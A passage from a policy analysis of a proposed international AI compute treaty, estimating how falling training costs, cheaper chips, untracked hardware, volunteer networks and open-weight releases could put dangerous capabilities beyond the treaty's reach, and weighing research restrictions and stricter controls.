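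*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*,

and it drops below a limit of *L* operations after

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *L*) / ln *g* years.

A capability might take 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train today, about as many as several leading open-weight models used. If *g* is 3, the compute required falls below 10²⁴ operations in about 1.5 years and below 10²², the level at which reporting begins, in about 5.7 years. If *g* is 1.5, these drops take about 4 and 15 years. For a capability that takes as much compute as Grok 4 did, the requirement would take 5.7 years to fall below 10²⁴, even at the faster rate.

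Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect the cluster size that needs monitoring to shrink at the same rate as the compute. If it starts at 16 H100-equivalents and falls threefold each year, it will be fewer than two after two years. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through hardware would probably be infeasible.

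A limit on training also misses abilities that a model gains by working longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

### The threefold estimate and its successors

The usual value of *g*, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Their range for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to annual gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

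Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho reports that recalculating the 2024 study's estimate with updated data gives a much wider range, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Ho's best guess for current progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out.

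Other recent estimates are also above three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found gains of four to five times a year when it used Meta's first two Llama families as reference points, with ranges that together run from one to ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method, measuring how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. The median was 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave 60. Its author expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

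This method is sensitive to single models. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is an improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. One reader who replied to the *Catch-Up* post thought its estimate was too high, but that a factor of three was too low for developers who are catching up.

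Catching up to the frontier is easier than advancing it, because a developer can distill a stronger existing model. In an early example that Ho cites, distillation preserved 97% of a language model's performance with 3% of the original training compute. The relevant rate for a treaty that denies a fixed capability is how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. Under a halt, developers could still distill the best existing models, but they would have no stronger model to distill when trying to surpass them. Efficiency would therefore probably improve faster for capabilities below the frozen frontier than for those beyond it.

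### Gains that depend on scale

A single value of *g* assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods. They described the benefit of a new method with a function *f*(*C*), defined so that the new method needs only

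*C* / *f*(*C*)

operations to match what the old one achieves with *C*. If *f* is constant, everyone gains by the same factor. If *f* rises with *C*, developers with more compute gain more.

Most of the changes the researchers tested had a small, constant effect. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. For the smallest runs, all known improvements together gave less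 than a hundredfold gain.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the result for large runs depends on a long extrapolation. But other small-scale evidence also points to slow progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined typical training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Together, the newer methods and data made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, or about 15 times over the whole period. Better data alone made it 12 times as efficient over that period, and better methods alone 3.7 times. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach reports that efficiency grows about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same.

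Volunteers and other small developers may have much to gain from new methods, although these results seem to suggest otherwise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that greater compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while efficiency mattered most below it. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to 2.5 × 10²¹. The Scher draft would have required approval for a training run of the first size, but neither approval nor a report for one of the second.

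Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small training run. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, small runs take around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations. A developer just under the draft's ceiling would have about 10²⁴ operations, nearly eighty times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the full 3,360-fold gain. Such a developer could use every large-scale improvement found so far. The two studies also used different measures. Mertens and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on synthetic data from stronger models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predicted text.

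The table shows what the different rates would mean for the capability that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations today.

| Source of the rate | *g* per year | Below 10²⁴ FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57 | 3.6 years | 13.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 2023 size | 2.1 | 2.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 8 months | 2.7 years |
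| MIRI, catch-up progress | 20 | 6 months | 2.1 years |

A treaty would itself change how fast training costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could slow progress in algorithms considerably, because some improvements show their value only in large runs, and researchers who couldn't conduct such runs might never notice them. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit could also redirect research toward making better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. Progress would probably slow at first, since today's laboratories would lose their usual way of testing ideas, but it might not stop.

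### Cheaper chips

Falling chip prices let more people afford a training run large enough to reach a compute limit, even though the limit itself, which is counted in operations, stays the same. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that rate continued, computing power equivalent to 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $68,000 five years later.

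Cheaper chips and better methods multiply each other's effect. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of *h* each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls from *K*₀ to

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ / (*gh*)^*t*.

If *g* is 3 and *h* is 1.49, a training run that costs $5 million today would cost about $56,000 in three years. If *g* is 1.5 instead, it would cost about $450,000.

However, the average performance per dollar of hardware hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. This average reflects what large companies buy, so a private group may pay more for the same performance.

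### Who reaches a capability first

Because better efficiency also helps the largest developers, Pilz and colleagues expect developers with the largest budgets to reach a new capability first, followed by medium-sized developers and then individuals or small groups. Most dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few well-funded companies that governments can watch.

The time between the first discovery and wider access serves as a warning. Pilz and colleagues call it the critical period, when governments can prepare defenses or restrict other things an attacker needs. Their model implies a rough length for it. If the leader spends *m* times as much on training as a smaller developer, whose budget stays the same, the smaller one follows after

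*W* = ln *m* / ln(*gh*) years.

If the leader spends a hundred times as much, the warning lasts about three years when *g* is 3 and 1.7 years when *g* is 10. Frontier training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If *g* is 3, each year of that growth would add about ten months to the warning for the next new capability.

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same methods and has to train their own model. Keeping methods secret can lengthen the warning. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and Mertens and colleagues found that private methods contributed as much as shared ones to the efficiency of smaller models. Publishing the weights can cut the warning to the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Some of the warning may also pass before the leader notices what its model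 can do.

The leaders' advantage could shrink as well. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that extra compute brings ever smaller improvements, so models with modest budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. The results of Mertens and colleagues show no sign of this at the frontier up to early 2025, when compute still explained most of the lead. The leaders' advantage is less secure in specialized models, and a small group could be the first to build a dangerous one. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundredth of the draft's reporting threshold.

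A cap on training could also remove the early warning that governments would otherwise get about the dangers of general-purpose models. The Scher draft limits licensed developers to approved methods, so someone who secretly trained at the same scale with newer methods could reach a capability before any licensed developer did. Governments would then have no earlier model from which to learn about the danger.

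### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. They call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary for three reasons. First, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold a year, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. Second, the requirement can also drop suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less compute, so a limit designed for current methods would not contain it.

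Sudden jumps in training efficiency are a serious problem for a compute limit, because a government can lower the limit on a schedule to keep up with steady gains but can't plan that way for an unexpected discovery. Planning is harder still because a method that looks unremarkable in small tests may matter a great deal at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an early form of the transformer was about 350 times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2023.

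The draft restricts work that would substantially improve general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need. It also restricts work on decentralized training that could escape monitoring, better AI chips and new ways to make them. An international office would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

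To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They also propose offering researchers other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

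Slower research would have one awkward side effect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that a very long training run is usually pointless, since a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money and still finish first. If these three grow by factors of *h*, *g* and *s* a year, the longest worthwhile run lasts about

*T* = 1 / (ln *h* + ln *g* + ln *s*) years.

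The paper uses current rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which give about 4.5 months. Its example of a strictly regulated world gives 740 days, about how long 16 H100-equivalents would need to complete 10²⁴ operations. In that example, hardware and software improve over 75% more slowly and spending grows only with the economy. Research restrictions would make such a long, hidden project worthwhile, although it would have to use methods that improved more slowly.

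### Objections to research restrictions

Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret programs, but they concede that a different approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the drafters estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let foreigners inspect classified programs.

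Deciding which work to ban would also be hard. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data mattered more than better methods, and the improvements came largely from filtering web pages more carefully. A company might do the same filtering to build a better search engine. An improved training method for a medical model could also work for a general-purpose one.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave existing knowledge in use. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. By learning the best existing methods, a less efficient developer could gain as much as it would from almost four years of efficiency tripling each year, without any new research.

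Scientific freedom is a separate objection that would remain even if enforcement worked. The drafters point to American precedents, including a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, and a 1951 law that lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. Neither precedent settles the matter. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. The rule also covers a narrow subject that few people study outside government, whereas a ban on better general training methods would affect much of academic computer science, including work that makes AI cheaper for universities and reduces its electricity use.

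Some scientists might accept limits voluntarily. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But AI researchers would have to give up a central aim of their field, perhaps for decades.

Research done by AI systems could also defeat the restrictions. Barnett warns that rules designed for human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding code changes on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. It treats the increase as a sign that AI is already helping with such work.

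AI help with research might accelerate progress even without more chips. Tadepalli modeled AI systems that take over a growing share of research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved, with progress accelerating in none of the slowest fifth of cases and 85% of the fastest fifth. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would create deliberately. Ho thinks these shortages would probably, but not certainly, prevent runaway acceleration.

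Data research may be the easiest part to automate within a treaty's limits. Patel and Han relay the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data simply by trying them. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10¹⁹ operations, the largest size Patel and Han used, in about ten minutes. That is about 140 runs a day. The draft would not require anyone to report runs of that size, and interviews with researchers would reveal little if an AI system had designed the experiments.

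## When a capability passes beyond a treaty's reach

In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had built web pages that could attack Firefox, read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not get the model to do the same to Chrome.

No treaty could now deny people the ability to carry out this attack on Firefox, because anyone can download the model's weights and the model fits on chips that the Scher draft leaves unregistered. A treaty might still slow the spread of the ability to carry out an equivalent attack on Chrome. Both attacks count as hacking, so anyone judging a treaty's reach has to assess each narrowly defined capability separately.

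A capability is beyond a treaty's reach once people can obtain and use it even if every member state fully complies.

### Five tests

People can obtain a capability by downloading a model that already has it or by training a new one. To train one outside a treaty's control, they need computing power from somewhere: the small amount that everyone may use without reporting it, a network of volunteers, or chips that inspectors do not monitor. If *C*(*t*) is the number of operations needed to train a model with the capability at time *t*, someone can reproduce it once

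*C*(*t*) ≤ max(*A*, *V*(*t*), *H*(*t*)),

where *A* is the unreported allowance, *V* is what volunteers can supply and *H* is what unmonitored chips can supply, including chips in countries outside the treaty.

The table turns these routes into five tests, using the limits in the Scher draft.

| Test | What to measure | Latest value | Breaking value | Aim it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Lag between closed and open-weight models | 4–7 months in hacking, about 3 in general ability | A closed model had the capability more than one lag before the treaty started | Denying a capability |
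| Use | Memory needed to run the published model | About 750 GB for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | 1,280 GB or less | Denying a capability |
| Reproduction | Operations needed to train a model with the capability | About 5 × 10²⁴ for leading open-weight models of 2025 | Below 10²² | Denying a capability |
| Pooling | Operations in the largest volunteer run | 4.8 × 10²³ | The number needed for reproduction, now about 5 × 10²⁴ | Denying a capability |
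| Coverage | Chips outside monitoring | No monitoring yet; 1% of chips sold would be about 310,000 | About 390 to reach 10²⁴ operations in 100 days; about 195,000 to repeat Grok 4's training | Denying a capability at 390, a halt at 195,000 |

A published model passes beyond a treaty's reach only if people can also run it. Just one of the training routes has to succeed, because once one group has trained and published a model, nobody else needs to train one.

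The use test gets easier to fail each year even if model sizes stay the same. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A registration limit set in H100-equivalents loosens at that rate for inference, although the draft's separate memory limit slows this somewhat.

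A developer reproducing a capability need not report a run below 10²² operations, but one willing to break the law could use more compute. The draft leaves groups of 16 H100-equivalents unregistered, and on its assumptions a group of that size could complete about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in six months. If the required compute falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations today will take 2.5 × 10²³ in 2.7 years. If it falls tenfold a year, the capability will reach that level in 1.3 years.

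The pooling test may be closer to failing than the table suggests, although the evidence is one network's estimated speed, which it probably did not sustain. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, Templar could complete 5 × 10²⁴ operations in only 64 days. It would also have finished all of Covenant-72B's training in six days, but that run was under way in December and its developers announced the result in March.

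If volunteer training runs had kept growing twentyfold a year since then, the largest would by now have used about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost ten times as many as Covenant-72B.

### A treaty that starts in November 2027

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Suppose a binding treaty took effect exactly when that year ended. If a closed model first has a capability at time *c*, and open-weight models follow after a lag *L*, the capability is public before a treaty that starts at time *T* whenever

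*c* + *L* < *T*.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI measured for hacking, the public would already have the capabilities that closed models had reached by April to July 2027. Other estimates of the lag move that date by a few months.

| Lag | Source | Closed models' abilities already public in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | Raschka, general ability | Those of August 2027 |
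| 4–7 months | AISI, hacking | Those of April to July 2027 |
| 6–7 months | Barry, hacking | Those of April to May 2027 |
| 8–10 months | Forum analysis, private tests | Those of January to March 2027 |

The last row comes from *How far behind are open models*, the analysis of 17 benchmarks. Even with the longest lag in the table, an open-weight model would match Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, by September 2027. If these lags hold, a treaty that began in November 2027 would be too late to keep anyone from getting the capabilities of today's best closed models on the market. It could still block access to capabilities that closed models gained after the dates in the table, if it stopped publication from its first day.

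A year would also be very fast for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If states signed an AI treaty in November 2027 and it took as long to enter into force, it would take effect in early 2032. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the public would by then have the capabilities that closed models had in the second half of 2031.

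Capabilities also seem to advance more in each month of delay than they used to. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the score rose by 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. It then rose by about 16 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because the scale shifts between editions, but Bogaart and colleagues report that a recent change of method moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average, which is too little to explain the difference.

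Finke warns that developers might use the months before an agreement's fixed expiry date to prepare for faster development. Similarly, if the start date is known in advance, publishers could rush to release weights before it. Governments could prevent this by restricting publication from the day they sign, even if the rest of the treaty takes effect later.

Delay weakens the other tests too. Scher and colleagues expect hardware to spread further the longer states wait, which would make it harder to track. They think governments probably have no large secret facilities yet but may build some once they understand how much AI matters to their power.

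### One percent of the world's chips

A treaty that found 99% of the world's AI chips would be an impressive achievement, but it might still leave enough for a very large training run. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, of which 1% is 157,000. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. If the untracked chips ran at 30% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would complete

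157,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about 80% of what Grok 4's training took and 400 times the draft's ceiling. Training at 8-bit precision could double the total.

The stock has since grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the following year, it would reach about 31 million by mid-2026. One percent of that is about 310,000, enough for 8 × 10²⁶ operations on the same assumptions, 60% more than Grok 4's training took. If growth continued at that rate, 1% would exceed a million by November 2027. A treaty could therefore track a constant share of the world's chips while the number of untracked chips rose every year.

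Public data could not reveal a shortfall of 1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only dedicated AI chips from five designers and counts them when they are delivered, and most of its estimates span about a factor of two. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records, and even those would not show where a chip went after its first sale.

Past smuggling suggests that 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Even the lower figure is about 1.5% of all computing power sold by then. A treaty that included China would have an advantage over those controls, because the Chinese government would have agreed to help find the chips.

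The total of 8 × 10²⁶ is still an upper bound on the computation one project could get from untracked chips, because their owners would have to bring them together. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 195,000 chips. At about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the rate at Colossus 2, they would draw around 160 megawatts, and a site that large would be hard to hide.

The alternative is to leave the 310,000 chips scattered, in about 19,000 groups of 16. If the loss of quality from training many separate copies follows Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained centrally with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-5. But someone would have to coordinate all 19,000 groups in secret, whereas Pluralis recruited its 330 machines openly, through a public website. A 1% gap in coverage therefore threatens a halt less than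 the arithmetic alone suggests.

It is a serious threat to the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. About 390 chips, or one in every 80,000 sold, could complete that many in 100 days while drawing only 0.3 megawatts. Even a middling data center has far more computing capacity than this. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. On the assumptions above, it could complete 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours.

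A treaty between the United States and China alone would not cover chips in other countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% would now be about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, 29 times the number needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days.

Monitoring only the leading laboratories would leave out even more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

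### What a halt changes for followers

A halt freezes the best closed model at capability level *F*. Open-weight developers who are still free to train and publish reach *F* after their usual lag behind closed models, and the gap closes.

In a long halt, the length of the lag between frontier and open-weight models hardly matters. If a halt lasted ten years, the public would have models at the frozen level for nine years with a twelve-month lag, and for nine and three-quarters with a three-month lag. The level determines what people can do in all of those years, so governments choosing where to stop should ask whether they could accept a model of that level running on anyone's unregistered chips.

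A treaty that also restricted the followers would slow them down, but nobody knows by how much. If matching the frozen frontier initially took as much compute as training Grok 4, the requirement would fall below a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in 5.7 years with a threefold annual improvement in efficiency, or in 2.7 years with a tenfold one. But followers can need much less compute than the leader used. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and from that starting point a threefold annual improvement would bring the requirement below the ceiling in 1.6 years.

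AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones. Under a halt, defenders lose this advantage once open models catch up, because no better closed model arrives. But they get years to prepare for a threat that has stopped growing, instead of a few months to prepare for each new one.

Developers outside the treaty would not have to stop at *F*. Finke assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a halt by the United States alone would soon lose its purpose. Finke also considers what happens if a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Members might then invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. That argument would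 be weaker under the Scher draft, because Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and the draft has detailed rules for projects in countries outside it.

The level of the limit also affects how much warning members get. Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal, which is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements, assumes a limit close to what one frontier data center could reach. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, an outsider would need a few hundred chips to pass it. By late 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave was installing new hardware within weeks, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, members would have little time to react.

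### Losses that states can and cannot repair

Once a model's weights or training methods are published, states cannot take them back. A treaty can then no longer control the model itself, and states can only restrict access to what people need to use it.

States could tighten the use test by lowering the registration limit, but this would make inspection much harder. To keep the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 off unregistered hardware, they would have to cut the memory limit from 16 H100s to about four. Inspectors already expect trouble finding groups of fewer than 100 chips, and they would then have to find far smaller ones. The same problem arises if states lower the training limit because reproducing a capability takes less compute than before.

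Volunteer networks are easier to disrupt while a training run is in progress. But if the organizers have already published a usable version of the model, stopping the network prevents only the improvement from further training.

Gaps in coverage are the easiest kind of loss to repair, because more states can join, police can find hidden chips, and monitors can track new chips from the factory. Old chips also become less important over time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading AI chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But developers replace old chips mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. If a treaty kept new chips under control, hidden old chips would stay useful until they broke.

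These repairs become less effective as the compute needed for training falls. If 195,000 untracked chips are enough to reach some level of capability today, and the required compute falls threefold a year, about 21,700 would be enough after two years and 800 after five. To make progress, states would have to find more than two-thirds of the remaining untracked chips each year.

The draft agreement keeps existing data centers, which also limits the time available to fix gaps in its coverage. A fix helps only if it comes before someone trains and publishes the model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept that a violator could then move quickly.

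### Reach as a matter of degree

One objection to these tests is that they treat a gradual change as a sharp one. Even after a capability becomes public, people still have to buy or rent chips, set up the model and perhaps accept a weaker version. A treaty that makes this slower or more expensive does some good, even if it cannot block access altogether.

For most kinds of harm, that is correct. Raschka's figures give a sense of how much delay a partial measure might bring. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier and the best American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open-weight model available would have been the American one, which was 84 days further behind. The real delay might have been longer, since American developers also learn from Chinese releases.

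How much a partial measure helps depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 groups attempt an attack in a given year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and reducing the number of groups to 100 cuts it to about 10%. If each group has a 5% chance, the same reduction still leaves the chance of at least one success above 99%. Partial denial therefore seems most useful against attacks that usually fail, as attempts to build a biological weapon probably would. For ordinary hacking, the total damage matters more than whether anyone succeeds, and a tenfold drop in the number of attackers could cut that damage substantially regardless of how often attacks succeed.

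The tests are still useful, because each failure changes what enforcement involves. Before publication, a government can give orders to a few known companies, but afterwards it would have to restrain everyone who has the file. States would also give up a great deal for a treaty like the Scher draft in order to deny a capability, not just make it more expensive. A government that wrongly believed others could not get the capability might put off repairs and defenses it needed.

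Harm may not follow immediately when a capability passes beyond a treaty's reach. Epoch AI reported that its polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the September poll came soon after GLM-5.3 appeared, and a survey of individuals would miss many attacks on companies.

### Early warning

Polls of this kind measure harm after it has happened, so they do little to help predict when a capability will pass beyond a treaty's reach. The most useful early sign is a closed model performing a dangerous task for the first time, even unreliably, because open-weight models may be able to do the same within months. The company that trained the closed model usually knows first, so states would get the longest warning if companies had to report such results, with the date, before releasing the model.

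States could then compare the lag with the time they need to act. The Scher draft gives members 120 days to gather their chips into declared facilities. The lag in general ability, at about 93 days, is already shorter than that. For hacking, the low end of AISI's range is about 120 days.

Members would also need to agree in advance on what counts as a match, since the choice between a lenient and a strict rule changed Epoch AI's estimate of the lag by two months. Epoch AI's new scoring method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, could help. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A treaty could treat a closed model as matched once an open-weight model had a 50% chance of being at least as capable on a test of the dangerous skill.

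For the use test, the figure to watch is the memory needed by the smallest open-weight model that can perform a given dangerous task. If it falls below 1,280 GB, unregistered clusters can run the model. If it fell to 32 GB, a single gaming card could run it, and registration would have almost no effect.

The corresponding figure for reproduction, the fewest operations anyone has used to reach a fixed level of ability, is becoming harder to track. Epoch AI's May 2026 table estimates training compute for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 but not for their successors, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. Without such figures, a treaty body could not tell how quickly its training limit was losing its effect. It could require licensed developers to report their compute, but developers outside the treaty would have no such duty.

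Volunteer runs are easier to watch because they recruit in public. A network's sustained speed over several weeks is a better indicator than how many people sign up or how large a model it plans to train. A network that sustained 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second could complete 5 × 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.

Coverage has the weakest indicators. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has mapped yet, and governments could find much of it with company records. The more important number is how many manufactured chips owners have neither declared nor shown to have been scrapped. Inspectors would have to know that number very precisely. The high and low estimates of smuggling into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than six times the number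 needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days.

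## Tighter treaties, defensive preparation and open release compared

People who agree that open-weight models weaken a treaty still disagree about what governments should do. Some want a stricter treaty as early as possible, while others would use the lag to prepare defenses. Supporters of open release think that restriction makes dangerous uses harder to see. A more moderate proposal would let developers publish a model only as widely as its test results justify. Governments could combine these policies, but each would direct money and political effort to different work.

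### Stricter control, as early as possible

The case for acting early is that control gets harder every year as chips spread to more owners. Scher and colleagues also expect the supply chain to become less concentrated. They would rather set the training limit too low than too high, because governments could raise a low limit later but couldn't recall a dangerous model that someone had published.

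The Scher draft already covers fairly small groups of chips and puts pressure on countries outside it. To deny people a fixed capability, a treaty would also have to ban publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. That ban would be relatively easy to enforce, because few companies publish strong open-weight models and their governments know where to find them. Lowering the registration limit would be much harder. Keeping GLM-5.2 off unregistered hardware would require a limit of about four H100s, which would cover any group of chips worth more than about $125,000 at 2025 prices. Inspectors would then have to visit university departments and small companies as well as data centers.

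Supporters of a strict treaty share some of the worry about surveillance. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it worked. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, expects attempts to deny a fixed AI capability to become more invasive and less effective. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

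Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would guard against abuse of the treaty with narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and transparency. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. It is a much weaker argument for a treaty against hacking skills, since the result without one would be more crime, which is bad but far less permanent.

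In some countries, the courts might also limit what a treaty could do. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

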